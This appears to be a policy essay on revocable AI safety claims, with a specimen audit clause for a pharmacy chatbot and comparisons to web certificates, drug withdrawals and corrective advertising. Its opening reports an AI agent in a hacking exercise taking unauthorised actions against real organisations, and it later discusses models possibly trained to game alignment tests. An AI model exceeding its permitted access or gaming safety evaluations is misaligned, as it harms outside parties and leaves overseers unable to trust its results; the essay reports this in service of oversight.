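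Evaluators also make mistakes. AISI gives the models it tests access to the open internet and turns off some filters. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. Disclosing its own failures this quickly makes an evaluator more believable when it reports other people's, but a company's revocation clause should still specify what happens if the evaluator's test was faulty.

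Customers, employees and victims also see failures that companies and evaluators miss, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But their reports are an uneven sample, because people notice a chatbot's rude answer more easily than a slightly wrong drug dose. It makes sense to let anyone report a failure to the checker and to require the checker to investigate within a fixed time, but a report alone should not revoke the claim.

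In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards exist. An audit of internal controls works well for checking claims about process, such as whether a company ran its tests on time. To check a claim about what a model can do, the auditors would also need the model with its safeguards off, and people who know how to attack it.

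The third premise, that someone other than the claimant can observe a failure, holds better for some claims than for others. Outsiders can check an error rate if they have the logs, and a capability if they have the model and enough time. It is much harder to check whether a company watched its own agents continuously, because that takes someone inside the company who can see the alerts that staff ignored.

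### Gaming the measure

A company that could lose a claim has a reason to keep the error count low. The pharmacy chain could narrow its definition of "harmful", or wait until the day after the audit to update its model. It could also have the chatbot refuse difficult questions, so the auditor should publish the number of refusals next to the number of errors.

Sampling real answers after the month has ended prevents one common form of gaming, since nobody can train a chatbot on conversations that haven't happened yet. But claims about severe risks depend on special tests, which the checker has to keep secret and replace regularly.

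Measures of whether a model has unintended goals are particularly easy to game. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on various alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also worries that auditing plans are ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could "cleanly" verify or falsify. That is a fair objection to a revocation rule for a broad claim such as "our models are aligned". For now, companies could apply the rule to narrower claims and present the broad ones as opinions.

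### Confidential evidence

An auditor may need evidence that the public can't see, such as patients' questions, attack methods or details of how a company trains its models. The usual solution is to let the auditor see everything but publish only the conclusions, so readers can't tell how much the company removed.

METR has negotiated different terms for different reviews. For its October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it asked for no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR could state that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it disclosed the omission. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most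 of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A revocation clause needs less disclosure than a full risk assessment. The auditor has to publish only whether the condition was met, on what date, and whether redactions affected the finding. The company may redact the evidence, but it should not be able to remove or delay the result. If the company has a veto and uses it, the auditor misses the deadline, and the claim ends under the missing-measurement rule.

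Some conditions are too sensitive to publish because they would show attackers where a model is weak. The company could give the full text to the auditor and publish a cryptographic hash of it. The hash wouldn't reveal the condition, but if the company later tried to substitute a weaker one, the new text wouldn't match the published hash. Changes made openly also need a record. For example, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences between them.

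### A specimen clause

Here is how the pharmacy chain might write its claim, using the second sample to guard against bad luck:

1. **Claim.** At most 1% of the answers that version 4 of our chatbot gives to customers' questions in English about medicines contain a harmful error. We make this claim from 1 March 2027.
2. **Harmful error.** An error is harmful if a customer who followed the answer could need medical treatment as a result. Two pharmacists judge each answer using our published guide and examples, and a third decides if they disagree.
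3. **Monthly audit.** After each month ends, the auditor draws 1,000 answers at random from the complete log. By the tenth of the next month, it publishes the number of harmful errors and the share of questions that the chatbot refused. The auditor also plants known errors and publishes how many the pharmacists missed.
4. **Suspension.** If the auditor finds 11 or more harmful errors, we mark the claim "suspended" wherever it appears, within one working day. The auditor then draws a second 1,000 answers from the same month and publishes the count within 14 days.
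5. **Revocation.** We lose the claim if any of these happens:
   - The second sample also contains 11 or more harmful errors.
   - We or our supplier change the model, its instructions or its sources before the auditor has tested the new version on 1,000 recent customer questions and found 10 or fewer harmful errors.
   - The auditor publishes no result by a deadline, for any reason, or finds that the log is incomplete.
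   - The auditor finds that a mistake in an earlier audit could have changed its result.
   - Twelve months pass and the auditor has not renewed the claim after reviewing the guide and the sampling method.
6. **Consequence.** Within five working days of losing the claim, we remove it from our website, shops and advertisements. We write to every customer with an account who used the chatbot while the claim stood, and say which condition was met and whether the claim proved false or merely lost its support.
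7. **Reports from others.** Anyone may send the auditor evidence that a condition has been met. The auditor replies within 14 days and publishes its finding.
8. **Confidentiality.** The auditor publishes no customer's question. We may not edit, delay or veto its results.
9. **Disputes.** The claim stays down while we dispute a finding. If a term in this clause is unclear, the reading less favourable to us applies.
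10. **Restoration.** We may make the claim again after two monthly audits in a row with 10 or fewer harmful errors each.
11. **Independence and changes.** We pay the auditor a year in advance and can't dismiss it during that year. We may withdraw the claim at any time by following point 6, but we may not loosen these conditions while the claim stands.

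## How revocation works in other fields, and whether retractions are heard

The pharmacy chain's clause works only if the claim is taken down and the customers who relied on it find out. Website owners, drug companies and, under the EU's AI Act, some makers of high-risk AI systems hold certificates or approvals that someone else can revoke. Revocation has a longer history for websites and drugs, where it has sometimes failed because nobody noticed it or because it took years.

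### Website certificates and the checks that browsers skipped

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs to check that it has reached the real bank. The bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls that web address. If a thief steals the secret half of the key, they can pose as the bank, and the authority should revoke the certificate.

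Every certificate contains an expiry date. The browser can compare that date with the computer's clock, without asking anyone, and it shows a warning if the date has passed. Revocation is harder because the browser has to learn about something that happened after the authority signed the file. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) describes the main methods:

- Revocation list: the authority publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, and the browser downloads it.
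- Online status check: the browser asks the authority about one certificate.
- Stapling: the website fetches the authority's answer itself and presents it along with the certificate.

All of these methods had problems. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) notes that a browser had to download a whole list to check a single certificate. It cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the lists' addresses were available, and another that found only 3% of certificates were on servers that supported stapling. *TLS hardening* (2014) discusses the recovery from Heartbleed, a software bug that exposed many websites' secret keys. Many browsers never checked for revocation, and others connected anyway when the check failed, as it often did on Wi-Fi hotspots.

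A browser that ignores failed status checks avoids blocking many good websites, because revoked certificates are rare. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a revocation rate of 1.29%, excluding mass revocations. If 13.9% of checks failed, equally often for good and revoked certificates, then about 1,390 of 10,000 checks would fail, and only 18 of those would involve a revoked certificate. A browser that refused to connect after every failed check would block 1,372 websites with good certificates to stop 18 with revoked ones. But a thief who can redirect people to a fake bank website can often block the status check too, so a browser that ignores failed checks offers little protection against the thief.

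Google sent Chrome a list of revoked certificates in advance, so that the browser didn't need to look up a certificate's status while connecting. In 2014 that list covered only some certificate authorities, and users couldn't tell which websites it protected.

Some certificate authorities are also too big to revoke, because browsers that stopped trusting one would cut off every website that depended on it. A frontier developer's safety claim could become too big to revoke in the same way if hundreds of deployers based their own claims on it. The checker would know that a finding against the developer's claim could invalidate all the others, and might look for reasons not to make it.

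### Why certificates now expire sooner

The industry has responded by relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, published a schedule for shortening maximum certificate lifetimes. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and the revocation never reaches browsers, the key stays useful for half the certificate's lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the final one.

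A new certificate can rest on old evidence. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the web address, but it could reuse that check for up to 398 days. The certificate could then last another 398 days, so the check could be 796 days old by the time it expired. The ballot text in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) cuts the reuse period to 10 days and the certificate's lifetime to 47 by 2029, which reduces the maximum to 57 days. AI safety claims have the same weakness, so the period for which a claim is valid should start on the date of the test. If a company tests a model in January and publishes a claim in December that lasts a year from publication, the evidence will be almost two years old when the claim ends.

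Not all certificate authorities wanted shorter certificate lifetimes. Ristić (2025) recounts that they refused to accept the 398-day limit voluntarily, and that Apple imposed it in 2020 and later drove the move to 47 days. Apple could do this because its browser decides which certificates to accept on its users' behalf. Helme reproduces the objection of one authority, TWCA, which abstained from the 2025 vote. TWCA thought going from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, and that websites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption altogether.

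### Makena's twelve years on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence that it is likely to help. Under this "accelerated approval", the maker has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena this way, an injection of a synthetic hormone for women who had previously given birth prematurely. The agency relied on a small study suggesting that the drug made another premature birth less likely.

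The confirmatory trial of the drug Makena found no benefit. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, and its maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA's presiding officer reported that the company, the agency's drug centre and members of the public gave presentations before an advisory committee voted. Both sides then had until 6 March 2023 to file written arguments. A month later the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect. Makena had been on the market for twelve years, including more than two after the FDA's staff concluded that it should be withdrawn.

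Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never had to force such a drug off the market before, because every earlier maker gave in once the agency made its intentions clear. The slow procedure had worked mainly as a threat. A company willing to go through it could go on for years selling a drug that had failed its trial and could cause blood clots and depression.

When the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, eight approvals for generic versions ended the same day because they all referred to Makena's approval (FDA, 2023). Similarly, a deployer's safety claim that rests on a developer's tests should be revoked when the developer's claim is. However, Covis (2023), the last company to own Makena, noted the FDA's acknowledgement that a limited supply was already in distribution when approval was withdrawn.

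Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approving a drug, and makers must report on their progress about every six months. Instead of a full hearing, the maker gets written reasons, a meeting with a senior official and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA first used these rules on the cancer drug Pepaxto, which it proposed to withdraw in July 2023 and withdrew in February 2024. That was much faster, but Pepaxto was no longer on sale in the United States, so its maker had less reason to fight. According to a legal analysis published by JD Supra, makers will probably still have an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing an approval.

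### Certificates under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need a certificate showing that they meet the Act's requirements. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess these systems, issues the certificate. *Article 44* of the Act limits certificates to five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to four years for other listed uses. The notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system.

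If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the company fixes the system by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the company can appeal. The article doesn't require anyone to tell the system's users.

A period for repairs makes sense for a product, which a hospital may depend on, but less sense for a public claim, which the company could keep advertising after its own assessor had found it untrue.

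Under another article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an assessor (a "notified body") that loses its authorisation must tell its clients within ten days. The national authority then assesses how this affects the certificates the body issued. A revocation rule needs a similar provision in case an auditor turns out to have helped its client write the results.

No useful record yet exists of how quickly notified bodies will act. Even on the Act's original timetable, which the EU amended in 2026, these provisions would have applied only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that the bodies that certify medical devices have warned there may be too few organisations to review AI. If so, certificates might expire because no organisation was free to renew them.

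### Lapse by default and revocation for cause

| | When it lapses | What revokes it early | Who decides | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificate | After 200 days at most | A stolen key, for example | The certificate authority | Get a new certificate |
| Accelerated drug approval | Never | A failed confirmatory trial | The FDA | Have a meeting and file a written appeal |
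| EU AI certificate | After four or five years at most | The system no longer meets the requirements | The notified body | Fix the system or appeal |
| The pharmacy chain's claim | After 12 months, or when an audit is late | Two samples from one month with 11 or more harmful errors each | The outside auditor | Dispute the finding while the claim stays down |

A claim with an expiry date lapses without anyone gathering evidence or accusing the company of anything, so there is little to appeal. To revoke a claim for cause, someone has to find evidence and someone has to judge it, and the company will want to answer.

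The biggest practical difference is who gains from delay. Makena kept its approval while the dispute continued, so its maker had good reason to ask for a hearing. If the approval had been due to end in, say, 2018 unless a trial confirmed the benefit, the company would have wanted to finish the trial and settle the matter quickly. The EU's early drug approvals come closer to this, because they last one year at a time.

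If a claim fails the day after it is renewed, an expiry date leaves it standing until the next renewal is due. Renewal can also become a formality. Software will renew most 47-day web certificates without human review, which is fine for checking something as simple as who controls a web address. But if a company renewed a safety claim by having a manager sign a form each January, the claim would have a new date without any new evidence.

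There are good reasons not to revoke a claim for cause as soon as someone reports a problem. The report may be wrong, and revocation can harm third parties. Suppose a hospital's own rules allow it to use the discharge-summary tool only while the vendor's 2% claim stands. If the claim is revoked overnight because of a scoring mistake, doctors, who also leave out medicines when they are tired, have to write every summary by hand the next morning.

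These are reasons to let the company answer before the decision becomes final, but the claim can be suspended in the meantime. Under the trade-off from advertising law, a claim that would do great harm if false should be suspended on modest doubt. One credible failed test will often be enough, long before anyone could prove the claim false. Since the product stays on sale, a short review by someone outside the audit firm is probably sufficient. The hospital should get a few days' notice of what the suspension means for its contract.

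### The Listerine order

A retraction can reach people and still leave them believing the old claim. The best-studied example is Listerine, a mouthwash advertised directly to the public as a remedy for colds since 1921. In the leading case, *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1977), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC order requiring the manufacturer to correct the claim in its own advertisements.

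The court approved a test of whether the advertisements played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief and whether that belief would outlast them. It found survey evidence for both. Each new advertisement then had to include the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". In print, the type had to be at least as large as the main text. On television, the words had to appear on screen while someone spoke them, with no music or other sound. The duty lasted until the company had spent about $10 million advertising Listerine, roughly a normal year's budget, so it could not escape the duty by not advertising for a year.

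The FTC wanted the sentence to begin "Contrary to prior advertising". The court struck out that phrase because the other rules would already draw attention to the sentence, and because the company might have acted in good faith and did not deserve humiliation. Judge Robb, dissenting in part, objected that the company could no longer publish a truthful advertisement about bad breath without a disclaimer about colds.

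Most of the false belief survived the compulsory correction, which ran for 18 months. *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, by Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, reports two surveys of the correction's effect on the public. One found that "salient beliefs", meaning belief in the cold claims weighted by how much they mattered to the person, fell by 21%. The other found an 11% fall in belief and a 6% fall in salience, which would combine to a drop of about 16% in salient beliefs.

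The researchers also showed the real television advertisement to people in a laboratory, where the same kind of score fell by 62%, from 8.1 to 3.1. Two corrections they had designed themselves did about as well. The researchers suspect that the advertisement worked better in the laboratory because people paid more attention to it. The company had spliced the correction into an old commercial that viewers had seen many times and could easily ignore at home, but people in the laboratory had to watch all of it. The laboratory result probably also looks better because it was measured soon afterwards.

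Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, found that the correction hurt the company's image only slightly over four national telephone surveys.

### Doan's pills and cigarettes

Stopping an advertisement doesn't end belief in its claim either. The maker of Doan's pills spent about $65 million over eight years on advertisements suggesting that the pills relieved back pain better than other painkillers. The FTC (1999) cited a survey taken six months after the advertisements stopped, in which 77% of Doan's users still believed this, as did 45% of people who knew the brand but didn't use it. People tend to prefer whatever brand they buy, so the advertisements can't account for all of the 77%. But even among people who used both Doan's and a rival, about 25% more rated Doan's as superior.

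The FTC ordered corrective advertising, though one commissioner dissented in part. In *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (1999), he called the evidence that the belief would last "extremely weak" and said he thought the order violated the company's right to free speech. An appeals court upheld the order in 2000.

Corrective advertising orders are rare. Gupta (2023), in *Correcting Corrective Advertising*, counts only two in the two decades between the Listerine and Doan's cases, both from settlements, and attributes this to the work of designing and monitoring each one. Some early corrections also promoted the product. The maker of Profile bread had to explain that its slices contained seven fewer calories than other bread only because they were thinner. In the approved script, a celebrity explained this and then praised the bread's delicious taste.

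Long delays seem to make corrections much weaker. In 2006 a federal court ruled that the big American tobacco companies had deceived the public, but the companies appealed for more than fifteen years and got the corrective statements softened. A study that followed 470 smokers and non-smokers found that the statements had no significant effect on anti-smoking beliefs, according to Walton College's *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*. Gupta's explanation is that people's beliefs were already fixed by then. Alternatively, most people may already have known that smoking was dangerous, which left little to correct.

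### The continued-influence effect

Psychologists have studied the same problem in experiments. The standard experiment, described in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, uses an invented news story about a warehouse fire, told in 10 to 15 short statements. An early statement implies that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrects this. When asked what might have caused the fire, participants still tend to refer to the flammable materials, even if they remember the correction. Researchers call this the continued-influence effect.

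*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes how researchers measure the effect of a correction. Some participants never see the false statement, some see it without a correction, and some see it with one. A correction usually brings people's answers closer to those of the group that never saw the statement, but often not all the way.

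How much influence remains after a correction is less clear. *The continued influence effect and situation models* cites two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many experiments. Chan and colleagues (2017) put the remaining effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. They also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse after a delay or after people had heard the claim many times.

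The effect may depend on the subject. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read something bad about a person and then learned that it was untrue. One experiment found a small lasting effect on their opinion of the person, and the other two found none. Nearly all this research uses made-up stories in which participants have no stake. Parents who have already given a child a chatbot may hold on to a claim that it is safe more firmly than volunteers hold on to a belief about a made-up story.

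*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found the continued-influence effect again with new stories. It also found that retractions worked better when they reminded readers of the original statement, apparently because readers could then see exactly what had changed. This is evidence against the once common worry that repeating a false claim in order to correct it would make people believe it more. It also suggests that "Contrary to prior advertising" might have been worth keeping in the Listerine correction.

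### How to write a retraction, and where to put it

A retraction should repeat the old claim, withdraw it plainly and replace it with the best current figure. Workado's email to its subscribers repeated the 98% claim but left out the lower test results, and Evolv's notice to schools didn't say which claims were misleading. The pharmacy chain could do better with something like this:

> In March we told you that at most 1% of our chatbot's answers about medicines contain a harmful error. That is not true of its answers in June. Outside pharmacists checked 2,000 of them and found 46 harmful errors, or about 2%. If you followed the chatbot's advice in June, please check it with a pharmacist.

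The notice contains no apology for the "inconvenience" and no praise for the chatbot. If the auditor had only missed a deadline, the notice's second sentence would say that the company no longer has the evidence to support the claim. The FDA chose its words about Makena with similar care. Its page for patients and doctors, *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, describes the drug as "not shown to be effective", which is weaker than calling it useless.

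The company should send the notice, since it has the customers' addresses and Walter and Tukachinsky's results favour corrections from the original source. An older experiment that Gupta describes found no difference between corrections from a government agency, a consumer group, the brand and a competitor, so at worst the choice of sender doesn't matter. The auditor should approve the text, because a company that writes its own retraction may write one like the Profile bread commercial.

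Removing the claim from a web page isn't enough, because few people will notice that a sentence is missing. The 62% and 21% results for Listerine suggest putting the retraction where people can't easily skip it. For a chatbot, that means showing it in the chat window before the next answer, with a button for customers to confirm they have read it. Customers who have stopped using the chatbot need an email or a letter. The claim should also carry its expiry date wherever it appears, so that someone who finds it in an old brochure can tell it has expired, just as a browser can tell when a certificate has.

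The notice on the website should stay up until enough people have seen it. The Listerine order measured this by advertising spending, but a company can count the visitors to its website. If 200,000 people saw the claim, the company could display the retraction in the same place until 200,000 people have seen it. With a fixed period of 30 days, a company that expected few visitors that month could retract the claim without many people seeing the notice.

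The appeals court in the Listerine case distinguished between notifying past customers, who may have been harmed, and correcting what future customers believe. Withdrawing a safety claim usually requires both. The developer must also tell deployers that based their own claims on its tests, so they can suspend those claims. People who never bought anything are the hardest to reach. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI summary won't be on the vendor's mailing list, so the vendor's contract should require the hospital to pass the notice on to patients.

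## Why companies would accept, avoid or weaken revocable claims

A company that shows a retraction in its own chat window will probably lose customers, and few laws would require it to show one. Companies will therefore make revocable claims only if they volunteer or someone powerful enough demands it. The claims must also stay informative once companies have something to lose by making them. The economics of product warranties gives some reason to expect that some companies will volunteer.

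### What a warranty tells the buyer

Someone buying a washing machine can't tell how long it will last, but the manufacturer has a good idea. A five-year warranty costs less to offer on machines that rarely break. If the difference in cost is large enough, only the makers of reliable machines will offer the warranty, and buyers can use it to identify those machines. Economists call this signalling. Sanford Grossman published a well-known version of the argument for warranties in 1981.

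A revocable safety claim could work the same way. Suppose a pharmacy chain earns an extra $10 million a year by claiming that at most 1% of its chatbot's answers contain a harmful error. If an auditor revokes the claim, the chain loses $20 million in business and reputation. When the chance of revocation is *p*, the chain's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

10 − 20*p*

which is positive as long as *p* is below 50%.

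A careful chain, whose chatbot makes harmful errors 0.5% of the time, has about a 15% chance of losing its claim through bad luck in a year of monthly audits. It can expect to gain $10 million − $3 million = $7 million by making the claim. A careless chain with a 2% error rate is almost certain to fail an audit, so it would lose $10 million. Only the careful chain therefore makes the claim, which lets customers tell the two apart without reading the audits.

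This works only if *V*/*L*, the claim's value divided by the loss from revocation, lies between the two chains' chances of losing the claim. Small changes to the rule can spoil it:

| Rule | Careful chain | Careless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly audits, revocation at 11 errors, $20 million loss | Gains $7 million | Loses $10 million |
| One audit a year, revocation at 21 errors | Gains $10 million | Gains $1.2 million |
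| Monthly audits, but the loss is only $8 million | Gains $8.8 million | Gains $2 million |
| Monthly audits, but three times in four the chain can loosen the condition before it loses the claim | Gains $9.25 million | Gains $5 million |

In the last three cases the careless chain also makes the claim, so customers can no longer use it to tell the two chains apart. Customers who realized this would pay less for the claim, so the careful chain would gain less than the table shows.

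The rule can also deter a company from making a true claim that leaves no margin for bad luck. A company whose chatbot has an error rate of exactly 1% would do better to claim "at most 2%", and customers would have to understand that the company expects the actual rate to be well below the stated limit.

Studies of real warranties give the theory mixed support. Joshua Wiener found in 1985 that cars and appliances with better warranties tended to be more reliable. But George Priest examined 62 warranties in 1981 and thought their terms better fitted another explanation, that manufacturers cover the faults they can prevent most cheaply and leave the rest to the owner.

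The $10 million could come from recruiting rather than from customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic, which he runs, because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but skilled AI researchers are scarce enough that their preferences matter.

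A bigger difficulty is that the seller has to know how safe its product is. A pharmacy chain can find out by having someone read a few thousand answers, but a frontier developer may not be able to. When Anthropic explained its new safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. If a company in that position stakes money on a safety claim, this shows its confidence, which is weaker evidence than a warranty from a manufacturer with years of repair records.

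### Saying nothing

In theory, buyers should be able to recognize an unsafe company by its silence. If the safest company publishes its error rate, buyers will assume that the others are worse. The second-safest then gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst company has no reason to publish. Grossman and another economist, Paul Milgrom, both worked out this argument in 1981. It assumes that publishing is cheap, that buyers can trust what they read, and that they notice when a company publishes nothing.

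Alan Mathios's study of salad dressings in the American market, before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s, shows how the argument can fail. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings in his study carried labels and most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers hadn't already taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

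Companies with good records also sometimes say little about them. In 2017 Xavier Font and colleagues found that the websites of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District mentioned only about 30% of what the businesses did for the environment. The researchers call this "greenhushing". The owners seem to have worried less about lawsuits than about guests expecting an uncomfortable stay. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 large companies by South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate advice, about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them.

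In a 2011 model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, an activist can audit a company and penalise it for publishing only its good environmental news. More pressure from the activist reduces exaggeration, but it also makes some companies publish less. A revocation rule would probably have both effects.

TechCrunch reported in August 2026 that frontier developers still wouldn't say how they would contain a rogue model. A developer might keep quiet because its lawyers advised it to, because the details would help an attacker, or because it has no good plan, and an outsider can't tell which.

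Buyers and reviewers could respond by treating silence as a bad sign. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies largely on what they publish and on their answers to a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, four of the nine companies did not answer the survey in 2026, and three of those four (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received failing grades. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their business customers can add their own safety controls. So a company may sometimes score badly because it disagrees with the questions. A hospital can get answers more easily than a public index can, because it can put the question in its tender documents and refuse to buy from a vendor that doesn't answer.

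### Saying something vague

Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague claims. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, advise AI companies on the reports that new state laws require. They warn that investors and regulators will compare those reports with everything else a company says. They cite a count of 16 securities class actions over AI in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023, which implies about 15 and 7 in those years.

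Some of their advice would make claims more accurate. They tell companies to write down the factual basis for each claim before making it, and to use each term in the same sense everywhere. They also suggest checking statements to investors for words like "all", "every" and "fully". In their example, a company has an incident-reporting system for one family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that the system covers all the products customers build on those models. Deleting "all" would make the claim more accurate.

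The advice on technical terms is less helpful to the public. After discussing the ruling on Cruise's "Level 4" cars, Pao and colleagues conclude that the "safer course is to use plain, nontechnical language" in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against an official definition. They also note that courts often treat general safety statements as puffery. A company that follows this advice reduces its legal risk by making its claims harder to test.

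Company lawyers have good reason to prefer vague claims. A company can lose in court for saying "Level 4" but probably not for saying "advanced self-driving," which is less informative. Because a careless company can also use vague wording without risk, buyers should give such wording no weight. If enough buyers ignored vague claims, a careful company would have a commercial reason to be specific, and its lawyers would have to weigh that against the risk of a lawsuit.

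### Not looking, or looking where the answer is easy

A company can also avoid triggering a condition by not measuring whether it has been met. New laws may give companies more reason to do this. Connecticut will require large frontier developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could later use these summaries to argue that executives knew a reassuring statement was false. A company can't legally skip the summaries, but its managers might discourage staff from putting concerns in writing.

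A company has much less to gain from not testing for danger if it bears the burden of proving that its model is safe. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic promised that if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. That month, it turned on its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version. In this case a company's own condition worked, though the safeguards came at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost.

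A subtler way to avoid revocation is to choose a condition the company expects to meet. Anthropic's safety roadmap shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell an ambitious goal from an easy one. One goal in February 2026 was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, and by 2 April Anthropic had declared it achieved. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, though Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

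Another goal was to find ways round the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. This was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in reaching it by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic itself built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result.

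Buyers can check whether a condition is too easy by asking which real products would fail it. If the pharmacy chain's auditor ran the same test on last year's chatbot and two rivals' chatbots, and all of them passed comfortably, buyers would learn little about this year's chatbot from the claim.

### How Anthropic rewrote its conditions

The fourth case in the table, in which the chain loosens its own condition, has a close parallel at Anthropic. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic listed what it would do if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready:

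- Use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers.
- If those weren't enough, withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one.
- If the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and without which the model can't run.
- Pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, and it kept two ways to relax its commitments. A footnote allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

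On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from the precautions it thinks the entire industry should take. Anthropic writes of those precautions that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. Both conditions depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply, and an outside auditor would have even less.

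Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so approaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned against regulation. And no single company could implement some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

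Another argument for the change is that it reduces the pressure to understate risk. If announcing that a model has crossed a threshold would halt a company's business, everyone who works on the assessment knows which answer the company needs, and even scrupulous people may find it harder to report honestly. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on how risky its models are, but it can report a high risk without automatically having to stop.

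Critics answered that people had relied on the old promises, regardless of what their terms allowed. Some still thought it better for Anthropic to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises than to drop them at the last moment. GovAI took a similar view.

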